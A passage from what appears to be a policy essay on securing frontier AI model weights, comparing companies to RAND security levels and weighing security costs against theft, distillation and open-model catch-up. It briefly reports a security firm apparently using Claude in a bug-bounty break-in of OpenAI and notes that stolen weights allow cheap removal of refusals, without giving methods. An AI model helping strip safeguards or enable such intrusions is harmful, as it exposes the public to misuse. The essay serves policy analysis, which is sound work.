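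The rating also fits earlier estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies broadly at level 3. Both estimates are informal, but together with the reviews they suggest that security has improved by at most one level since the spring of 2025, while the models have become far more capable.

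Attackers have also improved. In September 2026, a small Indian security firm used Claude to break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). RAND recommends such programmes from level 2 upwards, so the episode partly reflects good practice, and it doesn't establish that the firm could have reached any weights. But if AI lets three people do what once took a large gang, the measures RAND listed for level 3 in 2024 may no longer stop everyone they were meant to stop.

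The companies are responding. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). This is a sensible step, since RAND calls for experience with intelligence agencies at level 4, but a few hires aren't enough to reach that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies cover weight security, two more than had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but evidently fewer companies have protection against states.

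### The case against making this the top priority

Strong security slows research. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen's view that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Even Thiergart, who leads the effort to reach SL5, thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much.

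If security slows a developer by 10%, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year. For a developer four months ahead of open models, a theft could wipe out the whole lead. If it would, and only the lead matters, the security is worth the delay only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 30 percentage points. But a much smaller reduction could justify the delay, because a slower developer can speed up again, while nobody can recover stolen weights or restore their refusals.

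RAND's early measures also provide more security for the disruption they cause than its later ones. Removing stray copies and keeping weights off laptops should hardly slow research. Experts argued most about the measures at levels 4 and 5 that reduce productivity and collaboration the most. Cheap removal of safeguards is a good reason to finish level 3 now and start the slow construction work for level 5, but a weaker reason to put every researcher on an isolated network immediately.

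Any protection achieves less when open models catch up quickly, because guarding a closed model doesn't keep a dangerous skill from anyone once an open model has it too. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers thought smaller, openly available models could already do much of what Mythos could. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* later described a Zhipu model that matched the best US models at finding security bugs, though it trailed them elsewhere.

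Thiergart replies that theft isn't the only threat. A state that has caught up has even more reason to sabotage its rival's models or training data, and much of the same security would help prevent that. This is a good argument for protecting the systems that hold the weights, but it has little to do with cheap removal, since a developer could accept it even if refusals were impossible to remove.

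Distillation also lets rivals copy some of a model's skills by paying to use it. Securing the weights can't prevent this, although monitoring customers can make it harder. Distillation is only a partial substitute for stealing the weights, but a developer that protected its weights perfectly and ignored distillation would still lose part of its lead.

Weight security also does little about most of the people who can now obtain an unaligned model, because they can download one and few of them could break into a company at level 3. Better protection mainly stops states, insiders and anyone they might pass the weights to. That is enough to make weight security a top priority for a developer whose best model has a dangerous ability that no open model can match. DNA screening and faster software fixes should come first for a government worried about casual misuse of models already in circulation.
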